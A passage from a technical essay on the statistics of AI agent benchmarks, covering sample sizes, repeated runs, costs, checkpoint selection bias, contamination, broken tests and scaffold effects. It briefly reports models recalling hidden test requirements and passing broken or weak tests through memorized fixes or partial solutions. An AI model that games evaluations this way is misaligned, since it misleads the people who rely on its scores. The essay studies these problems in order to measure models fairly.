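$$K = \sqrt{\frac{w}{c}\cdot\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{\omega^2}}$$

attempts per task. The second ratio is 4 in Miller's example. If writing a task costs 25 times as much as having both agents attempt it, the best design has ten attempts per task.

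Most evaluators use somebody else's benchmark and can't add tasks, so they can gain precision only by repeating runs. The next table shows the minimum detectable difference, in points, for a fixed number of tasks. The first three result columns use Miller's assumptions, and the last uses Wang's rule for agents that score about 50%.

| Tasks | One attempt | Five attempts | Unlimited attempts | One attempt, Wang's rule |
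|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25.6 | 15.3 | 11.4 | 19.8 |
| 100 | 18.1 | 10.9 | 8.1 | 14.0 |
| 300 | 10.4 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 8.1 |
| 500 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 6.3 |

Running five attempts per task instead of one reduces the detectable gap by 40%, and unlimited attempts would reduce it by 55%. Under Miller's assumptions, a benchmark of 50 tasks can't reliably detect a 10-point gap, however many times the agents repeat it.

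Real leaderboards often have gaps far below these limits. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, analysed the public results on SWE-bench Verified with a test that corrects for comparing every pair of agents. The test detects a gap of about 6.3 points with 80% power. The top ten agents are all within 3.6 points of each other, and no two of them differ significantly.

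### Why nine runs can be enough for two points

Bjarnason and colleagues give much more encouraging estimates than Miller. They assume a standard deviation between runs of 1.5 points, the median in their experiments, and calculate that nine runs of each agent can detect a 2-point improvement and 36 runs can detect a 1-point improvement. Under Miller's assumptions, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 8,200 tasks with one attempt each, or 1,600 with unlimited attempts.

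The two calculations answer different questions. Bjarnason and colleagues ask whether one agent is better on the same 500 tasks, so the choice of tasks adds no error. Setting $\omega^2$ to zero in Miller's formula and solving for the number of attempts gives their formula:

$$K = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation of one agent's score between runs. With 1.5 points for $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ and 2 for $\delta$, this is 8.8, which rounds up to nine.

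For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the standard deviation between runs was 1.1 points. If a rival is equally variable and Wang's rule holds for the gap between them, nine runs of each agent would be enough to detect a gap of about 1.5 points on these 500 tasks. For a claim about tasks of this kind in general, the smallest detectable gap would be about 4.4 points with nine runs each, and 4.2 even with unlimited runs.

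So Bjarnason and colleagues' table suits a developer testing a change on a fixed set of tasks, but not a study of which agent is better at fixing software in general. It also lists a single run as enough to detect a 10-point improvement, but that holds only if the evaluator already knows the standard deviation between runs.

### What the runs cost

The table shows some of the costs of running agents on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that Ndzomga (2026) collected in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*. Most of the models are from 2025. SWE-bench Verified Mini is a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified.

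| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost of a run | Highest cost of a run | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline | 50 | $22 | $180 | $0.44 |
| GAIA | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | $0.85 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | $3.26 |
| Online Mind2Web (web navigation) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | $0.92 |

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, mostly with one run per agent. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that eight runs per agent would have cost about $320,000.

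Newer benchmarks with longer tasks can be far more expensive. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a single run costs from about $285 with Hunyuan hy4 to about $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra.

#### A budget for a five-point gap

Under Miller's assumptions, an evaluator would need 1,308 tasks to detect a true 5-point gap between two agents that fix software issues. One attempt by each agent at every task would cost about $8,500, at Ndzomga's median of $3.26 per attempt. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, so the evaluator would have to write 808 more.

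Alternatively, both agents could attempt the existing 500 tasks five times each, which would cost about $16,300. That is $7,800 more, or less than $10 for every task the evaluator no longer has to write. A good task is likely to cost more than $10 to write and check, so repeating the existing tasks is cheaper here. The repeats may cost even less than this, because *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one run over SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars for recent leading models, compared with about $1,600 at Ndzomga's median.

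For OSWorld 2.0 the answer is the opposite. One attempt by both Opus models costs about $112 per task. By Wang's rule, detecting a true gap of 4.6 points takes about 500 tasks with one attempt each, at a cost of $56,000. If differences between tasks account for a fifth of the variance, as in Miller's example, getting the same power from the existing 108 tasks would take 47 runs of each model, at about $570,000. The evaluator could spend $1,300 on writing each new task and still come out even. (The exact figure is fragile, because even unlimited runs on 108 tasks could only detect a gap of 4.4 points.)

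#### Running only some of the tasks

Some evaluators try to save money by running only part of a benchmark. Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that earlier agents solved in 30% to 70% of attempts, since tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails help little in ranking agents. On the benchmarks where this was workable, it removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the ranking. It doesn't preserve the scores, and it fails when a benchmark has few tasks of medium difficulty, such as SciCode, which has only four.

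Preserving an overall ranking is also easier than separating two close agents. Ndzomga reports that in the least favourable test, the best selection methods put 90% of pairs of agents in the same order as the full benchmark. The other 10% probably include many of the close pairs that an evaluator most wants to rank.

*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) replayed finished evaluations in random order to see how soon a partial run gave the same verdict as the full benchmark on which of two agents scored higher. A partial run counted as sufficient if the rate of wrong verdicts was at most 5%, it covered all the groups of tasks, and it left no more than a quarter of comparisons undecided. Meeting these criteria took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld, a benchmark of agents that operate apps, 25% on τ-bench and 90% on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Lite, even 95%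 wasn't enough.

Stopping early can therefore save a lot on some benchmarks and almost nothing on others. Huang also aims only to reproduce the full benchmark's conclusion, which may itself be due to chance.

### Very hard tasks don't remove the need for numbers

Wang considers the argument that an agent benchmark can have fewer than a hundred tasks because a model can't guess its way through a long programming job as it can through multiple-choice questions. By the same argument, if an agent solved a famous open problem in mathematics, nobody would dismiss the result because it was only one task.

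Wang replies that such a success is informative only because it is so unlikely. On a benchmark of such problems, every agent would probably fail, and the evaluator would learn nothing. If agents succeed often enough to produce a useful score, success on these tasks isn't so unlikely, and the usual statistics apply after the initial surprise.

One success can show that an agent is capable of something, but not that it is better than another agent. If agent A solves one very hard task and agent B solves none, their results differ on only one task, which would often happen with two equally good agents. If B solves no task that A fails, A would have to solve at least six tasks that B fails for the exact McNemar test to give a p-value below 0.05.

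The defence is partly right, because scores near zero vary less, so a gap of a given number of points takes fewer tasks to detect. By Wang's rule, telling 5% from 10% takes about 220 tasks, whereas detecting a 5-point gap near 50% takes 785. But most of these benchmarks have fewer than 220 tasks. With 66 tasks, the minimum detectable difference at such low scores would be about 9 points, which is larger than the 5-point gap.

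Hard tasks are also expensive to run. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, between 83% and 99% of each model's spending went on tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $664 per unsolved task and $101 per solved one. When two agents both fail a task, the money spent on it adds nothing to a pass-or-fail comparison between them. Wang suggests that if benchmarks keep getting smaller and harder, each task will probably have to provide more information.

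### Graded scores instead of pass or fail

Failed attempts contain information. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of research benchmarks, attempts that scored zero still passed 52% to 66% of their test cases on average, and stronger agents tended to come closer to a full solution.

Partial credit can also reduce the variance, because pass-or-fail scores have the largest possible variance of any scores between 0 and 1 with the same average. But it can shrink the gap between models too, and power depends on the gap relative to the noise. On OSWorld 2.0, the two Opus models were 4.6 points apart in completed tasks but only 0.2 points apart in partial credit.

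Partial credit helped a little in distinguishing models on *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work with 25 tasks per setting and eight attempts at each task. On single-turn tasks, after a correction for multiple comparisons, the leading model, Sol, was significantly ahead of two rivals on graded scores and of one on full passes. Sol's average graded score was 0.638, but the 95% interval was still 30 points wide, from 0.484 to 0.784.

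#### Credit for beating the reference

Dong and colleagues go further and give credit for results better than the reference solution. Their method needs a task with a measurable quantity $J$, such as speed or a contest score. An attempt that fails the basic validity check gets zero. Otherwise its score is

$$\min\left(3,\;\max\left(0,\;\frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right).$$

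If the baseline $J_{\text{base}}$ is 400 and the reference $J_{\text{ref}}$ is 800, a result of 800 scores 1 and a result of 1,600 scores 2. The logarithm and the cap of 3 keep a few extreme results from dominating the average. On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, the top 5% of tasks would account for 79% of the total score under a linear score but 11% under the logarithmic one.

Dong and colleagues tested the method by re-scoring published results and counting tiers, meaning groups of agents that the benchmark can't separate. On ALE-Bench, with the median human contestant as the pass mark, five models passed 39 of the 40 tasks, and the top ten formed a single tier. The graded score split the same ten into three tiers, though with only 40 tasks, they consider the robust finding to be at least two. Partial credit below the human level made no difference, because the leading models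 differed in how far they exceeded that level.

Dong and colleagues tried a higher pass mark, requiring agents to match the contest winner. This split the newer models into two tiers, but 89% of the older ones scored zero on every task, so their scores could not be used to rank them against each other.

The gains were smaller on other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tiers in the top ten, pass or fail | Tiers in the top ten, graded |
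|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster algorithms) | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster software; seven models) | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 4 | 3 |

Graded scores helped where the best agents had already exceeded the pass mark. On MLE-bench, where pass/fail scores still separated the top agents, graded scores added noise from a few extreme results and divided the agents into one fewer tier.

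Dong and colleagues also re-ran 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 whose tests measure a quantity but report only pass or fail. Four models made three attempts at each task, for about $115 in total. Pass or fail results didn't separate Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a task about speeding up a portfolio calculation, all three passed every time, but the median speedup was 10.9 times for Opus 5 and 1.3 times for the other two. Over all 13 tasks, the graded comparison separated four of the six pairs of models, only one more than pass or fail did. That additional pair was no longer distinguishable when they compared only the passing attempts.

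Most agent tasks have no such quantity. For example, a customer's refund is either correct or incorrect. Dong and colleagues found such a quantity in 18 of the 89 tests in Terminal-Bench 2.0, but in none of the tasks they sampled from SWE-bench Verified (30 tasks), OSWorld-Verified (30) or τ²-bench (20). To detect a smaller gap on tasks without one, an evaluator still has to add tasks or attempts.

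## Keep the test tasks unseen, unselected and correct

More tasks and more attempts reduce random error, but they don't help if a developer publishes the luckiest of ten versions, if the agent has already seen the answers, or if the tests reject correct work. Confidence intervals don't account for these errors either.

### The best of ten versions

Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints during training and runs each once on 100 tasks. All ten have a true success rate of 50% on these tasks. If the run-to-run variance averages 0.16 per task, a single score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.16/100}$, or 4 percentage points. The scores will therefore differ by luck alone, and the developer picks the checkpoint with the highest score.

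Each score is roughly $50 + 4Z$, where $Z$ is a draw from a standard normal distribution, so the top score is $50 + 4M$, where $M$ is the largest of ten draws. $M$ is below $x$ only if all ten draws are, which has probability $\Phi(x)^{10}$. Differentiating this gives the density of $M$, and its mean is

$$E[M] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 10\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{9}\,dx \approx 1.54,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the normal density and cumulative distribution. The winner should score about 56%, which is 6 points above its true rate.

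| Versions tried | Expected excess, in standard deviations | Expected excess if the standard deviation is 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10.0 |

A 95% interval of ±7.8 points around the winner's score would exclude the winner's true success rate on these tasks 22% of the time instead of 5%.

Checkpoints usually differ in ability, so choosing the best one is worthwhile. If their true success rates and the sampling error both have a standard deviation of 4 points, the top scorer of ten will on average score 8.7 points higher than a typical checkpoint, but its true rate will be only 4.4 points higher. Half of the measured gain is therefore due to sampling error.

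The cleanest remedy is to compare versions on a separate set of tasks, called a validation set, and run only the chosen version on the test set. Its luck on the validation tasks then doesn't carry over to its test score. Splitting 100 tasks in half would raise the standard error on the test half by 41%, so with a small benchmark it is better to take the validation tasks from elsewhere, such as another benchmark of similar work.

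The developer should also choose the rule for selecting a checkpoint before seeing any test scores. "The last checkpoint" and "the highest average over three validation runs" are both reasonable rules, but choosing between them afterwards is another way of selecting on the test set.

If a developer has already picked a version by its test score, a fresh run of that version on the same tasks removes the bias from lucky attempts. In the example, its expected score is 50% again. The developer should report the fresh run alone, because averaging it with the first run would keep half of the bias. The version may also have won because it happens to suit these 100 tasks, and correcting for that takes new tasks.

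#### When only one side has selected

A team that tunes an open-weight model might try ten versions on a benchmark, report the best score, and run a proprietary model once for comparison. If the two models are equally good, the open-weight model will appear to lead by about 6 points. A paired test doesn't fix this, because the difference between the two scores still includes the bias.

Selection sometimes favors the proprietary model instead. Its developer may try many prompts, tools and stopping rules in its own scaffold and publish the best result, while the open-weight model gets a single run in a default scaffold. Outsiders can't count the versions the developer discarded. If both sides choose from the same number of versions and their scores are equally noisy, the two biases roughly cancel, but it is simpler if neither side selects on the test set.

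#### Selecting the tasks

Benchmark makers can introduce a similar bias through their choice of tasks. Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, chose the final 100 tasks of a coding benchmark because they were difficult for current leading models. This leaves more room for improvement, but it can put the models used to filter the tasks at a disadvantage.

Suppose agents A and B each solve half of all tasks, their results have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, and the benchmark's maker keeps only the tasks that A fails. If both agents repeat their earlier results, A scores 0% and B scores 25%, even though they are equally good. Filtering against several models spreads the disadvantage among them, but a model released later does not share it.

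### Tasks the agent has already seen

Contamination means that test material has reached the model before the test, usually through its training data. Partly because of contamination, OpenAI stopped reporting scores in February 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create in 2024. The benchmark's tasks come from public repositories, so the problems and their fixes can easily end up in training data.

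In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 knew the reference fix and had 15 turns to draw out details, while a separate model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced details of the problem and the exact change to a Django username check. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word. OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions.

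GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

This is convincing evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how many points each model gained. An evaluator can estimate that by comparing scores on familiar tasks with scores on new or altered ones.

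#### Altered tasks

DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, was meant to avoid contamination. According to Epoch AI, its makers wrote 113 tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects concerned. A later benchmark, MaxxBench, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of those tasks and updates the tests to match. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ran two open-weight models on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

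With 89 tasks, the standard error of each drop is at most about 7 points ignoring the pairing and the repeated attempts, and probably much less when they are included. So the drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points are likely to be real, but the difference between them could easily be chance. The altered tasks may also simply be harder. The comparison includes no proprietary model, so it can't show that open-weight models depend more on familiar tasks than proprietary models do.

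The evidence on Kimi K3.1 Pro is more specific. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a four-part harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale and gives no vocal ranges. When Qin and colleagues prompted the model to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. During normal work, the model stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. A language model made these counts, and some of the rules could be good guesses, since musicians commonly know the vocal ranges. But guessing doesn't explain a result by Schaeffer and Räuker that Qin and colleagues cite, in which the model kept following a hidden rule after the researchers had edited a task file to contradict it.

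Nobody knows how many tasks this recall helped the model pass, but even one changes its score by more than the difference between its announced score and that of Opus 5.5.

#### Old and new tasks for proprietary models

*FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026) allows a rougher comparison between an old and a new set of coding tasks for leading proprietary models. The scores include partial credit. Cognition makes the coding agent Devin, and the table includes its own model, SWE-2.

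| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

Some drop was inevitable, because the new reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average and the grading is stricter. The large differences between the drops need explaining. SWE-2 fell from third place to last among these six models, which could be because it was tuned with the old tasks in mind or because it handles larger tasks badly. Distinguishing between these explanations would require new tasks of the same difficulty as the old ones.

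Agents don't always score lower on new tasks. In the *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), three agents attempted a public case from each of 41 families of electrical engineering problems, then a newly generated case from each. All three did at least as well on the new cases. Codex, for instance, got 38 perfect results on the public cases and 40 on the new ones. This is good evidence that the agents hadn't memorized the answers, but weaker evidence about whether they had trained on the same kinds of problem, because the new cases belong to the same families.

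#### Removing leaked questions

Qin and colleagues also tested four open-weight base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training. They let each model keep writing after it answered a benchmark question, then checked the extra text for other questions from the same test set. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the 164 HumanEval problems with their reference solutions. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first place to last.

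The adjusted score is a severe lower bound. On HumanEval it is 3.7%, or 6 of 164 problems, but only 6 problems had not leaked, so the model solved all of those. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, it answered about 97% of the unleaked questions correctly. It may have seen those questions too without reproducing them in the test, so they aren't a clean sample. The leak is well established, but the 16.6-point drop doesn't measure how much the leak raised the score.

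This method requires the base model, which owners of proprietary models rarely release. Contamination may therefore be reported more often in open-weight models partly because they are easier to inspect. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that proprietary developers have acknowledged the problem in their own releases. OpenAI attached a note about memorization to GPT-5.5's score on SWE-Bench Pro, and Anthropic reported that its screens had flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench.

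Without access to the training data, statistical detectors can suggest that a model has seen the test tasks, but they don't prove it. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) applied two detectors to models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. Most of the model families triggered a warning on at least one benchmark, but the researchers had no record of the training data to check the warnings against, and they call the signals suggestive.

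### Broken tasks

OpenAI's second reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified was that many of its tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One, for example, imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that wasn't in the description.

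The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that this is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. The true share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362, but o3 usually solved those, so tests that reject correct work should be rarer among them. Epoch AI considered the benchmark's error rate relatively low in 2025, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

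OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and in July 2026 it audited that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks based on their instructions, tests and earlier attempts. OpenAI then ran two separate reviews of the flagged tasks. In the first, AI agents investigated each task several times with access to its code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task and formed a view before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

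Both reviews found that most of the flagged tasks are broken. They don't independently confirm the total, because both started from the same 286 tasks and would miss any fault that the filter missed.

#### How broken tasks change a ranking

Let $b$ be the share of broken tasks, $q$ an agent's success rate on the sound ones and $g$ its success rate on the broken ones. Its score is

$$(1-b)\,q + b\,g.$$

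If no agent can pass a broken task, $g$ is zero and the highest possible score is $1-b$. With 30% of tasks broken, the maximum is 70%, and a true gap of 10 points appears as 7. The ranking is still right on average, but the benchmark needs 43% more tasks to be as informative as one with no broken tasks.

Broken tasks can change the ranking if agents pass them at different rates. Suppose 30% of the tasks are broken. A solves 60% of the sound tasks and 10% of the broken ones, while B solves 55% and passes 40%. A then scores 45% overall and B scores 50.5%. B might pass more of the broken tasks because it memorized the original fixes, or because it writes partial solutions that weak tests accept.

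The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. By the engineers' count only 482 tasks are sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 105 of the 249 broken ones. Tests that check too little can explain some of these passes, but the engineers named that as the main fault in only about 69 tasks. At least 36 of the passes were therefore on tasks with a different main fault, mostly of kinds that should make passing harder. In some of these, the model could have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. OpenAI found on SWE-bench Verified that models that had seen a problem were more likely to pass its underspecified tests, so broken tasks can increase the effect of contamination on scores.

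Dong and colleagues rescored agents on SWE-bench Verified with stricter tests, which rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. Among the top 30 agents, the group that the benchmark couldn't separate from the leader shrank from 23 to five. The stricter tests also reversed the order of 8 of the 18 pairs of adjacent agents whose scores had differed. But deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many pairs, so the original order within those pairs was probably noise.

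An audit can itself bias a comparison. OpenAI examined tasks that o3 often failed, an efficient way to find tests that reject correct work. But removing the faulty tasks found this way would raise o3's score more than that of a model that had passed some of them. To compare two models fairly, the auditor should choose tasks at random or examine both models' failures equally closely, and decide which tasks to remove without knowing which model passed them.

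### Secret tasks and outside checks

Keeping tasks secret protects them from contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from finding the broken ones. One of Ganhotra's examples is "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI published no results for other companies' models and didn't describe the tasks or how it had checked them.

Secret benchmarks can also be very small. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private code licensed from companies and has ten tasks, each attempted eight times by every agent. The leading agent, built on Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. As an estimate of the agent's success rate on tasks of this kind, that score could have a standard error of 5 to 15 percentage points, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Testing proprietary models also limits secrecy, because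 the evaluator has to send the tasks to the owner's service, whereas an open-weight model can run on the evaluator's own computers.

*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), by contrast, publishes everything, including the tests and reference solutions, so anyone can check the tasks. It relies on the tasks being newer than the models' training data, and that protection weakens with each model trained after the release.

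Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail, and that companies' internal benchmarks should meet the same standard. The trail would include the results of manual review, the tasks removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, the checks for leakage and the remaining uncertainty. It would also include a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. OpenAI's audits of the two SWE-bench variants fall short of this standard because OpenAI published its findings without its verdict on each task.

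Most of this can be done while keeping the tasks secret, but the list of unstated requirements would tell developers what to train for, so it would be safer to show it only to an outside auditor until the benchmark is retired. As a compromise, Pigott released 24 of the 100 tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE, with their graders, and kept the other 76 secret. If the 24 are a random sample and outsiders find no fault in any of them, the upper end of the Wilson interval for the fault rate is still about 14%. If scores later rise faster on the released tasks than on the secret ones, that could reveal contamination, but with only 24 released tasks the difference would have to be large.

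## Run open-weight and proprietary models under the same conditions

Even when the tasks are sound and unseen, the set-up can decide which model comes first. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 scores 83.1% when each runs in its developer's scaffold (OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code). When both run in Terminus 2, a scaffold from the Terminal-Bench team, Fable 5 leads by 80.4% to 78.2%. Evaluators also choose the hardware, the grading software and the service that runs each model. Each of these choices, like the scaffold, can move a score by several points, and more runs don't average out the shift.

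### Memory and processing power

During an attempt, the agent works in a container, an isolated software environment with its own share of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that when the company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own servers, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of container faults. The servers killed any container that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's hosting service allows short excesses.

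Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six resource limits, from the strict one to none at all:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate from the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| As recommended, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% | about 2 points (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points (p < 0.01) |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented crashes. The score hardly changed because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the extra resources must also have helped the agent solve tasks. For instance, it could install large packages or run test suites that need a lot of memory.

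One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network. Some models start by installing the usual Python data-science packages, which under tight limits uses up the memory before they have written any code. Others implement the mathematics from scratch, which takes very little memory. A resource limit can therefore change the gap between two models even when it is the same for both. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction across several of its own models, though the size of the effect varied, and it didn't rigorously test other companies' models.

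On 227 SWE-bench tasks with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. If attempts at these tasks vary as much as Devstral-2's did in nano-agent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.7 points, so the effect is barely detectable.

Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups match, and adds that simple binomial intervals span 1 to 2 points. The intervals are much wider on 89 tasks. At a score of 60%, the 95% interval for one run is ±10 points, and narrowing it to ±2 points would take about 2,300 independent tasks. Terminal-Bench's margins of about 2 points cover only variation between runs, which is enough for measuring a hardware effect on fixed tasks. A claim about command-line skill in general needs a gap much larger than 3 points. By Wang's rule, the gap must be about 10 points if each model runs once on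 89 tasks.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the resources guaranteed for each task and a higher limit at which the system stops the container. An evaluator should use the same two values and the same time limit for both models. A benchmark's own limits can also be too tight. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page reports fixes to 28 of the 89 tasks, some of which hadn't given valid solutions enough resources to finish.

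Anthropic has also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because busy services respond more slowly, though it hasn't measured the effect. Alternating the two models' attempts over several days would spread these changes across both models.

Infrastructure problems can also remove tasks from a score. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini. A score of 70% on 477 tasks could become anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500. A comparison should therefore use only the tasks that both models could attempt.

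### The scaffold

Devstral-2 scored 63.5% in one scaffold and 34.9% in another, but studies disagree about how typical such a difference is.

The reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0's leaderboard found large differences between the same model's scores in different scaffolds. Claude Haiku 4.5's scores in two scaffolds were 22 points apart, and Opus 4.5's scores in four scaffolds spanned 15 points. The span was 8 points for Opus 4.6, 6 for Qwen3-Coder-480B and 4 for Gemini 3 Pro.

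In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found smaller differences between scaffolds. They ran two models in three scaffolds, with one attempt at each of 50 command-line tasks per scaffold. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. They also repeated runs with nothing changed. No scaffold was consistently best. Four of the models also attempted a larger set of 445 tasks. In eight of the twelve pairwise scaffold comparisons on that set, the 90% interval excluded a difference of more than 5 points.

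#### Why the results differ

Nobody controlled the conditions behind the leaderboard entries, so a gap between two scaffolds may partly reflect other differences, such as the date or the reasoning setting. Chance explains little of the gap, because with five attempts per task, the scores of four equally good entries would typically span only two or three points.

Vats and Golev gave all three scaffolds nearly the same system prompt, which removes one of the main ways scaffolds differ in normal use. However, they limited Goose and OpenHands-SDK to 40 turns and could not limit OpenCode. With MiniMax, Goose ran out of turns on eight tasks, so the limit may explain part of its deficit of only four tasks. With fifty tasks and one attempt each, the study can reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more, and the interval for Goose's deficit runs from 0 to 18 points. The study is therefore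 weak evidence that scaffold effects are small.

Liu and Han use more tasks than the other two and include a control they lack, which is repeating the same run. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as repeating the run, while switching models changed 26%. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives a cruder example of why this control matters. On 15 τ-bench tasks, an identical rerun raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 73% to 87%, a difference about as large as the spread between scaffolds.

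Some pairings of model and scaffold do show large effects. Qwen3.8-27B's success rate on the 445 tasks was 8 to 9 percentage points lower in OpenCode than in the other scaffolds. One possible explanation is that when a response reaches the maximum length, Claude Code prompts the model to continue but OpenCode doesn't. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the maximum length, and 33 of them failed. Raising the maximum increased successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which supports this explanation, but the increase isn't statistically significant (p = 0.076).

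With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks over two runs, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the other 445. That 14-point gap is the largest of 21 differences on the hard tasks, so selection bias has probably exaggerated it.

Other controlled tests show the same pattern. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 tasks in three scaffolds. For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six scaffold comparisons showed a significant difference, of 1.7 points. The third model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two.

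A current model probably performs about equally well in most scaffolds that work properly with it, but connecting the model and scaffold properly can be difficult. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

#### Which scaffold to use

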